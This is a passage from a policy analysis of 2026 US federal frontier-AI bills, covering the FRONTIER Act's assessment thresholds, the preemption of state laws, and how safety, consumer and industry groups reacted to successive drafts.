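Critics of regulation worry that a federal regime would slow American AI companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government opposed state laws on frontier AI because it feared they would chill development. Freedman argues more narrowly that the technology changes too fast for officials to write perfect rules and freeze them in place. This supports letting evaluators update their methods, but somebody must still decide how much danger is acceptable, and a private market has no special authority to make that choice.

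The July bill limits IVO assessments to the largest developers, which partly addresses the concern about cost. A start-up would not have to pay for an assessment, but neither would a company with $4 billion in revenue and a very dangerous model. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If training became cheaper and smaller companies caught up with the largest developers, officials would have to ask Congress to extend the requirement to them.

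Safety and consumer groups have objected mainly to the override of state laws. The June draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws aimed at AI model development. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating." Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it would override state laws.

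In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Groups representing industry, labor and civil society also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). ARI responded more favorably to the July version, but still with conditions, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

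The July bill narrowed the override to disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California and New York laws, but it had no three-year limit. States could help enforce the federal rules but could no longer write stricter ones on these subjects. The bill would therefore have let many officials bring charges under rules written by one official, whose mistakes no state could correct.

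None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues, who call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. If one passed, New York's office could keep writing its own rules, and developers would have to satisfy two rule-writers who might disagree. The change may also have made the FRONTIER Act harder to pass. Obernolte was still in talks with Trahan in early December but had not formally joined the revised bill.
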